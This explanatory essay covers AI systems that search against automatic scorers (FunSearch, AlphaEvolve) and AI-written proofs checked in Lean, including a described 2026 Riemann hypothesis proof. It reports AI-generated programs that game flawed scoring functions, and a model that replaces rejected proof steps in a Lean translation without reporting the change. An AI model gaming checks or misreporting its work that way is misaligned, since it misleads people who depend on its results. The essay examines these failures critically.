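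End-to-end robot models have also improved with more training. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise one such model's success rate from 17.3 to 97.6 percent on LIBERO-Long, a set of longer manipulation tasks. This suggests that better training could remove much of the clumsiness in Duggan and colleagues' experiment without a symbolic planner. However, the tasks did not include the Tower of Hanoi, and the result does not show that the model could handle an extra block it had never trained on.

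## Finding new algorithms by searching against an automatic score

A plan validator only accepts or rejects plans. Many problems in engineering and mathematics have better and worse answers rather than a final right one, and a program can score each answer. A harness can then keep the best answers so far and ask the model to improve on them.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that works this way. One of its tasks was bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a rule decides which bin each goes into. The classic "best fit" rule chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch used a language model to write new rules, ran each on sample data, and put two of the better ones into the next prompt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues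 report that, on lists twice as long as those used in the search, the resulting rules used on average 0.44 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum over ten runs, compared with 3.90 percent for best fit.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch. The new system can change hundreds of lines using only thousands of replies from the model, whereas FunSearch changed a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions.

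### The loop

Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that helps assign jobs to machines in its data centers. Each job needs both processor capacity and memory, so a machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, even if half its processors are idle.

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve the existing rule, marks the lines it may change and supplies a scoring function, which here runs the rule in a simulator using records of past workloads. The harness picks a program from its database and puts it in a prompt with some earlier programs and their scores. The model returns an edit. The harness applies it, runs the new program and stores it in the database with its score, then repeats the process. It favors programs with high scores but also keeps some that differ from them, because a weaker program may contain an idea that proves useful later.

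The rule that came out of this is short. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler prefers machines with higher scores. The two fractions add up to the least when c equals m, so the rule favors machines on which the job would use up processors and memory evenly. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes. A machine with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −2.5. A machine with 4 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −4.875, because the job would take half its processors and leave most of its memory stranded.

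The rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity after the company began using it across its data centers. A bad rule could have wasted capacity, but it could not have sent a job to a machine without room, because the scheduler excludes those machines before it applies the rule.

### Why many bad attempts can be worth making

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time therefore has a 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 percent, chance of producing at least one right answer in 500 attempts, even though the model itself has not improved.

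Those 500 attempts would contain about 5 right answers, so a random pick would still be right only 1 percent of the time. Voting helps only if no wrong answer turns up more often than the right one. A perfect checker would find the 5 right answers. A checker that wrongly passed 1 percent of the bad ones would also let about 5 of them through. About half of the answers it approved would then be wrong, so a checker has to be more accurate when right answers are rarer.

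Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, in *Large Language Monkeys*. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs that come with tests, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43 percent with a single attempt. But the benchmark's tests identified the successful fixes. A programmer with a new bug may have no such tests, and choosing one of the 250 attempts at random would on average bring the rate back to 15.9 percent. Brown and colleagues state that higher coverage directly improves performance where a program can verify the answers, as in coding and formal proofs.

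The results also show that p varies greatly between problems. If every attempt at every bug had a 15.9 percent chance of working, 250 attempts would fix practically all of them. Even a 1 percent chance per attempt would fix about 92 percent. The model's chance per attempt was therefore probably well below 1 percent for most of the 44 percent of bugs that remained unfixed, and it may have been zero for some.

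AlphaEvolve can do more than repeated sampling because it builds on its earlier successes. One program it developed for finding ways to multiply matrices took 15 edits. If each useful edit had a 1 percent chance, a model would make all 15 in a row about once in 10^30 attempts. A harness that recognized and kept each improvement would need about 100 attempts per edit, or 1,500 in total. This works only if each intermediate program scores better than the one before it.

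### The 4×4 matrix result

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and training or running a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. The ordinary method of multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so using his method on the grid of blocks, and again each time two blocks are multiplied, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

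AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 multiplications. It works with ordinary numbers and can be applied to blocks of larger matrices, so it can speed up their multiplication too. Novikov and colleagues call it the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in this setting in 56 years. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, had found a method with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed for ordinary numbers, but they do not work on blocks.

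The language model improved a conventional program that searches for the 48 multiplications, rather than writing them out itself. For example, it added random noise and a penalty that pushed the numbers toward whole or half values. The scorer recorded the fewest multiplications the program reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. It also rounded the numbers before checking them, so the method is exact. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that across 54 combinations of matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known count on 38 and improved it on 14, which leaves two where it fell short.

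The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that the 4×4 result had much practical value. The original algorithm uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes three ordinary multiplications. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calculated that the algorithm might therefore take anywhere from 50 to 144 multiplications for matrices of ordinary numbers. In the same month, Dumas (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, answered this objection with a version that uses only rational numbers.

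The gain is still small. On large n×n matrices, the work grows roughly as n^2.792 instead of Strassen's n^2.807. Theorists have known for decades of methods with much lower exponents, but these are too cumbersome for practical use. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes how AlphaEvolve has since helped lower the record exponent from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The researchers' own optimization method achieved about 60 percent of the reduction, and AlphaEvolve's changes to that method added the rest. Two months later, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) used a different optimization procedure to reach 2.37115924.

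### Gains inside Google and elsewhere

Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve's engineering results with code that specialists or compilers had already optimized.

| Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning data-center jobs | Rule in use at the time | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications when training Gemini | Experts' rule | 23% faster, and 1% off total training time |
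| Running FlashAttention, a core step of many language models | Compiler's optimized code | 32% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip | Highly optimized design | Unnecessary bits removed |

The 23 percent speedup shortened training by only 1 percent because training involves much other work, but a 1 percent saving is still worthwhile on runs as large as Gemini's. The circuit result is weaker because other design software later found the same simplification independently.

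Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report published a year later, lists many more uses. On a power-grid problem, AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14 to over 88 percent. It also cut by 20 percent the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. The report selects successes and does not give the number of failed attempts, so readers can't tell from it how often a new user should expect such gains. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026, according to Beyer (2026), a product manager there, so more outsiders can now find out. Users have to supply a starting algorithm and their goals.

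### Mathematical problems with and without experts

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems that involve finding an object with the best possible value of some property. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them, many of which probably have no better solution, and beat it on about 20 percent. One improvement was on the kissing problem, which is to place as many balls as possible around a central ball of the same size so that all of them touch it and none overlap. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls, one more than the previous record. More balls may fit, since the best proven upper limit is 868.

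Davis complained that Google DeepMind had described only the problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, and had not disclosed how much human work each one took. Two of AlphaEvolve's users at Google DeepMind and two mathematicians, one of them Terence Tao, addressed part of this complaint in a larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). The study describes 67 problems, including those on which AlphaEvolve did worse than earlier methods. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

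For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a good object rather than construct one directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One slow, expensive call to the language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. In another mode, they asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works at every size and scored it at many sizes. One such construction inspired a new paper by Tao.

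AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem wrote the advice in its prompts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring functions that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Working out what to measure can take far longer than stating a familiar mathematical problem, which may take only a few hours.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve was best at finding results that known ideas could reach but that nobody had found because trying all the combinations took too long. They do not recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight. It also struggled when the score didn't show which attempts were closer to a solution. For example, in a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, counting the touching pairs would have scored a near miss no better than cylinders far apart.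 They used the distances between the cylinders instead, which worked better.

### Removing evolution or weakening the model

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed parts of FunSearch one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They ran each version five times on the task of building a large mathematical object called an admissible set.

| Version | Runs that found the full-sized set |
|---|---|
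| Full system with Codey, Google's code model | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One population of programs instead of several | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: the same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton: the model writes the whole construction | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

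Two successes out of five, compared with none, is weak evidence, but the full system also found larger sets on average than the versions with parts removed. StarCoder came close enough to beat the previous record for a related quantity. Searching with random edits did much worse and stopped improving, even with more than 50 million programs. For AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues report that results also got worse without evolution, without background information in the prompt, or with only a small language model.

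The value of a stronger model depends on the problem. On one fairly simple inequality, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but could beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Sometimes a mixture of models did better than the expensive one alone, perhaps because the cheap model added variety.

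In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) cast doubt on how much the elaborate selection of programs contributes. They compared simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem. Sampling programs independently and keeping the best one matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model random earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, did so on six.

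These results contradict the earlier experiments less than they seem to. The method that did best still passed earlier programs to the model. Gideoni and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much stronger than the model FunSearch used in 2023 and may depend less on selection. None of the three methods got beyond 438 balls on the 11-dimensional kissing problem, far short of AlphaEvolve's 593, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

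Restating the problem improved results more than changing the search method did. On one problem where lower scores are better, every method improved the record only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

### Programs that exploit a flawed score

A search keeps whatever scores well, including programs that exploit a mistake in the scoring function. Georgiev and colleagues observed this and called it a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was a scorer that checked a condition only at selected points. If a curve must never drop below zero and the scorer checks it at a thousand points, a program can earn a high score with a curve that drops below zero between those points. Using language models as judges also created loopholes.

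The formula for the chance of success over repeated attempts also gives the chance of these accidents. If each program has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploiting a flaw, a search through 10,000 programs has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one that does. If that program scores higher than the legitimate ones, the harness puts it in later prompts and the model builds on it. A scorer that works well for testing a few programs by hand may therefore fail when a search uses it to pick the best of thousands.

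Random variation in the scores causes a milder form of the problem. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for harnesses that call a model several times to answer competition mathematics questions. The searches had tested each harness only three times, so luck partly determined which ones won. On new questions, all the winners did worse than a simple majority vote over the model's answers. Testing each harness more times reduces this effect but takes more computing.

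Developers can also check the final result more strictly than the search checked its candidates. Google tested the scheduling rule on workloads that the search had not used. For the FlashAttention code, the search compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version produced correct outputs for every input. Zadeh's matrix result came from approximate calculations, but a separate program checks the final numbers exactly.

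A formal proof can show that a whole design is correct. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes a newer Google DeepMind project that used teams of AI agents to improve programs for quantum computers. *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents cut the resources needed for one arithmetic routine more than 290-fold and proved their designs correct in Lean, a proof checker. A design that used fewer resources because it computed the wrong thing would fail that check.

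### Does the model or the scorer deserve the credit?

There is a good case for crediting the scorer and the people who write it. The scorer rejects the model's false suggestions, and without it a harness could not tell the 5 good attempts from the 495 bad ones. Different search methods often reached similar results with the same scoring function, and stating the problem better improved all of them. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so Google's harness does not seem to be essential either. Even random edits did better than Romera-Paredes and colleagues had expected, which they attributed to the program skeleton and the evolutionary loop.

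Automatic scoring and evolving programs through random changes are both much older than language models. Mathematicians could already check a proposed way of multiplying matrices in 1969. But researchers who evolved programs had to design the random changes by hand for each kind of problem. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried this for comparison, they kept having to add operations, even though they knew what good solutions looked like. The method now works on so many problems mainly because a language model supplies general knowledge of programming and mathematics.

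The model produces good results often enough for the search to find them, and the scorer makes those results trustworthy. The division between these roles is not entirely clear, because on many of the mathematical problems the model wrote a conventional search program, and that program found the record-breaking object.

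## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A search finds the loopholes in a careless scoring function, but the program that checks proofs written in Lean has very few. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. Google DeepMind's agents used it to prove their quantum designs correct. Leonardo de Moura began developing Lean in 2013, and his *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, has 2.5 million lines.

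### A theorem in one line

Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a complete Lean theorem that fits on one line:

`theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof is after the `:=`. The proof is a single word, short for reflexivity, the rule that anything equals itself. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, must check that the two sides are the same number. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 by repeatedly adding 1, and it defines addition with two rules: n + 0 = n, and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. Using the second rule twice turns 2 + 2 into (2 + 0) + 1 + 1. The first rule turns that into 2 + 1 + 1, which is 4. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, the kernel rejects the proof.

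Most theorems need a proof longer than one word. The statement 0 + n = n looks like the first rule, but the zero is on the left instead of the right, so the proof needs induction. The statement holds for 0 because 0 + 0 = 0. If it holds for some n, then 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1, so it holds for the next number too. Lean has commands called tactics that find steps like these and write them out. A bug in a tactic won't make Lean accept a wrong proof, because the kernel checks every proof in the same way, whether a person, a tactic or a language model wrote the steps.

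Because the kernel checks each step, a model can make thousands of mistakes and still deliver a correct proof. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99 percent of the time. As with the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, it would almost never get them all right in a single attempt. If the kernel checks each step and the harness prompts the model again after a rejection, the model needs about 1,010 tries. Even a model that is right only 10 percent of the time would finish after roughly 10,000 tries, and the 9,000 wrong ones would be left out of the finished proof. This calculation is a little optimistic, because a valid step may not help complete the proof, just as a legal move in chess can lose the game, and the kernel can't identify which valid steps are worth taking.

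Anthropic asked its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. All 650 ideas from the first session failed, but the work led to a smaller result on the same subject. Anthropic reports that the Lean version of this result passes Comparator, the standard validation tool.

Langley (2026) makes the same point about software in *We have proof automation now*. Once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, at least in theory. The engineers who verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing it, which is why few programmers had tried to prove their software correct. A model that keeps trying until the checker accepts its proof reduces that work.

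### Olympiad problems with and without Lean

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past olympiads. A language model suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a symbolic program worked out what followed from them. AlphaProof, announced that July, wrote its proofs in Lean and learned from the ones that Lean accepted. Together with a new version of AlphaGeometry, it solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

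A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, without a proof assistant. Olympiad graders marked Google's answers, and three former medalists marked OpenAI's. A system from another company, Harmonic, also solved five problems, writing its proofs in Lean. Google's best system had needed formal tools to come close to gold in 2024, but in 2025 these tools gave no advantage in the number of problems solved.

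That is good evidence that the models themselves have improved. It isn't a pure test of a model answering once, because Google's system followed several lines of reasoning in parallel before settling on an answer. But neither model had an outside program to check its arguments, so the models must have become much better at producing sound steps or noticing bad ones. In their post *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), seven leading users of Lean, conclude that AI has become very good at proving theorems "both formally and informally".

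Without a checker, experts still had to read every answer. They can do that for six problems with known solutions, but hardly for thousands of pages of new mathematics.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is the claim that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on one particular line in the plane of complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann used this function to study the primes, and the positions of its zeros determine how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for that number is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

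Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes his announcement at length. His timeline starts on 6 October, with a related result from OpenAI, and ends on 16 November.

The argument derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used for the easier, related problem of counting the points on a curve in a finite number system. He built a polynomial that equals zero many times over at each of those points, as (x − 1)³ has a triple zero at 1. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if each point accounts for m of them, there are at most d/m points. Finding repeated zeros involves differentiating the polynomial, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, which had kept the method from working on ordinary primes.

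Alpöge had seen two different ideas work together in a simplified problem, and he guided Claude to a real setting that resembled it. Claude then suggested replacing the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link in the chain replaces one repetition. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of about √X links. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

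This account comes from Alpöge himself, and the model doesn't appear to have worked alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running report on mathematics and AI, noted that the result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. Lean could not have supplied that guidance, because its kernel rejects false steps and has no means of detecting that a toy problem resembles a deep one.

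Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and that the code contained no comments. Alpöge and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to release it. The mathematics in the note did not persuade specialists, one of whom told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

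### The four checks

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had written Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging Lean code from AI systems. His four questions were whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. On 21 November, Lean's users and developers reported in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof had passed all four tests, and declared "full confidence" in it.

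The first question was unusually easy here because Mathlib already contained the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it 20 months before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's argument, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it. Volunteers also combined the proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which does not involve the zeta function. It states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that this is true if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is, so a hidden error in Mathlib's definition of the zeta function would not matter to someone who started from the inequality.

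Compiling the code means having Lean process every file without an error. This is hard when the proof is large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported file.

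The third question is needed because code can compile even when its symbols don't have their usual meaning. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign as multiplication, and the second proves that "1 + 0 = 0", which is true under that definition. The usual tools of the time reported no errors. Such a trick could be hidden in many places in seventeen million lines. Sonny made six misleading files, and all six compiled. Three also passed every kernel, and only someone who read the statement and the definitions behind it would have caught them.

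Comparator deals with this by starting from a file that people trust. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's directory of software packages, the trusted file states the theorem but leaves the proof blank, and a second file contains the submitted proof. The program checks that both files state the same theorem and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Rute's trick would fail because the trusted file uses ordinary addition. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community wrote a trusted file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and an independent tool confirmed the match. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this test for any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed, and puts such proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to cheat.

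Lean's kernel can itself have bugs. Its developers had to fix some in August 2026, and de Moura writes that AI agents are very effective at finding such flaws. A model that searches long enough against a faulty kernel might find a "proof" of something false, just as AlphaEvolve found programs that exploited a faulty score. The developers responded by checking the same proof with several kernels written in different programming languages, since a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in all the others.

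Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, under close supervision from Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organization. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, checked by Lean's official kernel, that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent. This guarantee matters because Claude also helped write the Riemann proof that con-leche checked. Another kernel, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into Rust, made in case Lean's own compiler has a fault. People unconnected with Anthropic wrote other kernels. All of these kernels accepted the Riemann proof. Anyone who distrusted Anthropic, which had gone public the day before the announcement, could repeat the checks themselves.

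On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of an ordinary proof of the same theorem. Its author, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had worked without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, which AI models had helped them find. Language models can therefore be useful for finding problems in a written proof, but an author can dispute their objections, unlike a rejection by a proof checker's kernel.

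### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Most of OpenAI's October 2026 results had far less human help. The company released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, and Torres, citing Quanta Magazine, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt. Buzzard estimates that about 45 percent of the papers came with some Lean code. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had come with Lean code.

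All three withdrawn papers lacked code, but three papers are too few to show that the code kept errors out. About 55 percent of the papers had no code, so if errors were equally likely in papers with and without it, there would still be a 17 percent chance that all three fell in that group. If the three papers shared one mistake, as Buzzard's wording suggests, the chance rises to 55 percent. The three withdrawals also give little idea of how many errors remain in the roughly 400 papers without code, because they came within a day, when hardly anyone could have read those papers. The better reason to trust the checked papers is that a wrong sign in a Lean proof would normally stop it from compiling.

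Having Lean code also did not guarantee that a paper's main theorem had been checked. The Xena post counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code never states the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that has been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. Buzzard thinks OpenAI released the papers before finishing some of the formal proofs. He expected the others to pass the four tests, but when he wrote in November, many of the papers had not yet undergone all four.

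The release contains theorems that Lean has confirmed, papers that it has confirmed only in part, and papers that readers must judge for themselves, as with any other manuscript. The last group is the largest. Only three withdrawals followed immediately, which is a mildly encouraging sign of the model's ability to reason without a checker. The olympiad results are firmer evidence because experts graded every answer.

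### Navier–Stokes and the paper beside the code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds, one of its Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that the company also fully formalized the result in Lean. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes the later argument over how to divide credit between people and machines.

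OpenAI also published an ordinary written proof, but *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to it. When a model translates a written argument into Lean and the kernel rejects a step, the model can replace that step with one that works without reporting the change. The Lean code then proves the theorem, while the written proof still contains the bad step.

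Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because ordinary mathematical language can be ambiguous. That result is about all possible texts, and it doesn't prevent an expert from settling what one particular theorem means. Their complaint about Navier–Stokes doesn't overturn the theorem. If the formal statement is right and the kernels accept the proof, the theorem is true whatever the paper contains. The complaint should worry people who want to learn from the paper, since they may be studying an argument that nobody has checked. This problem didn't arise for Alpöge, who published no paper.

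### Whether the statement means what people think

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. It compiles, and most readers would accept it. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a statement too easy would be more dangerous, since a model would prove it and everyone would think the intended theorem had been proved.

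An expert can spot the zero in Buzzard's example at a glance, but some statements are very long. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib because the library lacked the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions that matter. He writes that the strongest evidence that the statement is right is Axiom's proof of it, since a wrong list of groups would probably have made the theorem false.

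This is the same weakness as a planning validator with a missing rule, and a better model doesn't remove it. People have to read the definitions, or reuse ones that others have already read. The Riemann hypothesis was a favorable case because Mathlib's contributors had already done that work. Avigad and colleagues support a large effort to formalize mathematics but fear lasting damage if people rush it. Future theorems that relied on a library full of unread definitions would have the same problem as Axiom's.

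### A proof that nobody can explain

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody understands the proof or can take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that it was correct. The second objection was out of date within hours, when the Lean and Mathlib communities published the results of their tests. Few long proofs have passed tests this strict, and human referees do not offer full certainty either.

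The objection about understanding is harder to answer. Maier reports that nobody can explain the proof from beginning to end, and that Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered large parts of it. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true partly because they can use the reasons to solve other problems. The Clay Institute's rules partly reflect this. The prize requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

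How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the theorem. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now use them without that assumption, and without understanding Alpöge's code. Someone who wants to adapt the method to a different problem has gained much less so far. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. A model might help with that too, but a checker can't measure whether an explanation is good.

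A result can also have both a readable proof and a formal one. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results from 20 November by how well mathematicians had digested them. The Riemann proof ranked last, and a result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, ranked first. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, who proved the Euler result, relied heavily on AI but wrote a proof that people can read and published a Lean version with it. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to produce a Lean version of their own paper.

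## How much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the software around it

Few programmers write formal proofs, but most write tests, which are small programs that run the code on sample inputs and check the results against the correct ones. Tests are a weaker check than Lean, because code that passes may still fail on an input nobody tried. But a failed test produces an error message, which a language model can read before trying again. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code work this way.

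### One round of a coding agent

Suppose a hotel's booking program crashes when a guest reserves a room for 29 February, and a programmer asks Claude Code to fix it. The harness sends the model this request with some instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a request to search the project's files, and the harness runs the search and adds the results to the conversation. The model then opens the file that handles dates, changes one line and requests a test run. Two tests fail, and an error message shows that the program has added a year to the date and is trying to look up 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist. The model rewrites the line, runs the tests again and, if they pass, reports that it has finished.

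The model decides what to read, what to change and when to stop, and the harness carries out its requests. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three harnesses of very different sizes. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call to the model, OpenCode sends 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, which it can use to read files, edit them and run programs. The agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, according to its developers' page, *mini swe agent*.

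### The argument from Claude Code's source code

In 2026, after Claude Code's source code leaked, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the product proved him right. He pointed to a file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, where the program chooses what to do based on a condition. In his view, Anthropic wrote these rules because language models are too erratic for work that must be right every time. He concluded: "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He also called the product far from perfect and its symbolic code a mess.

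Whether Claude Code counts as a hybrid depends on how broadly one defines the word. The claim that its rules explain its success is easier to test. Marcus describes the rules but does not compare Claude Code with a version that lacks them.

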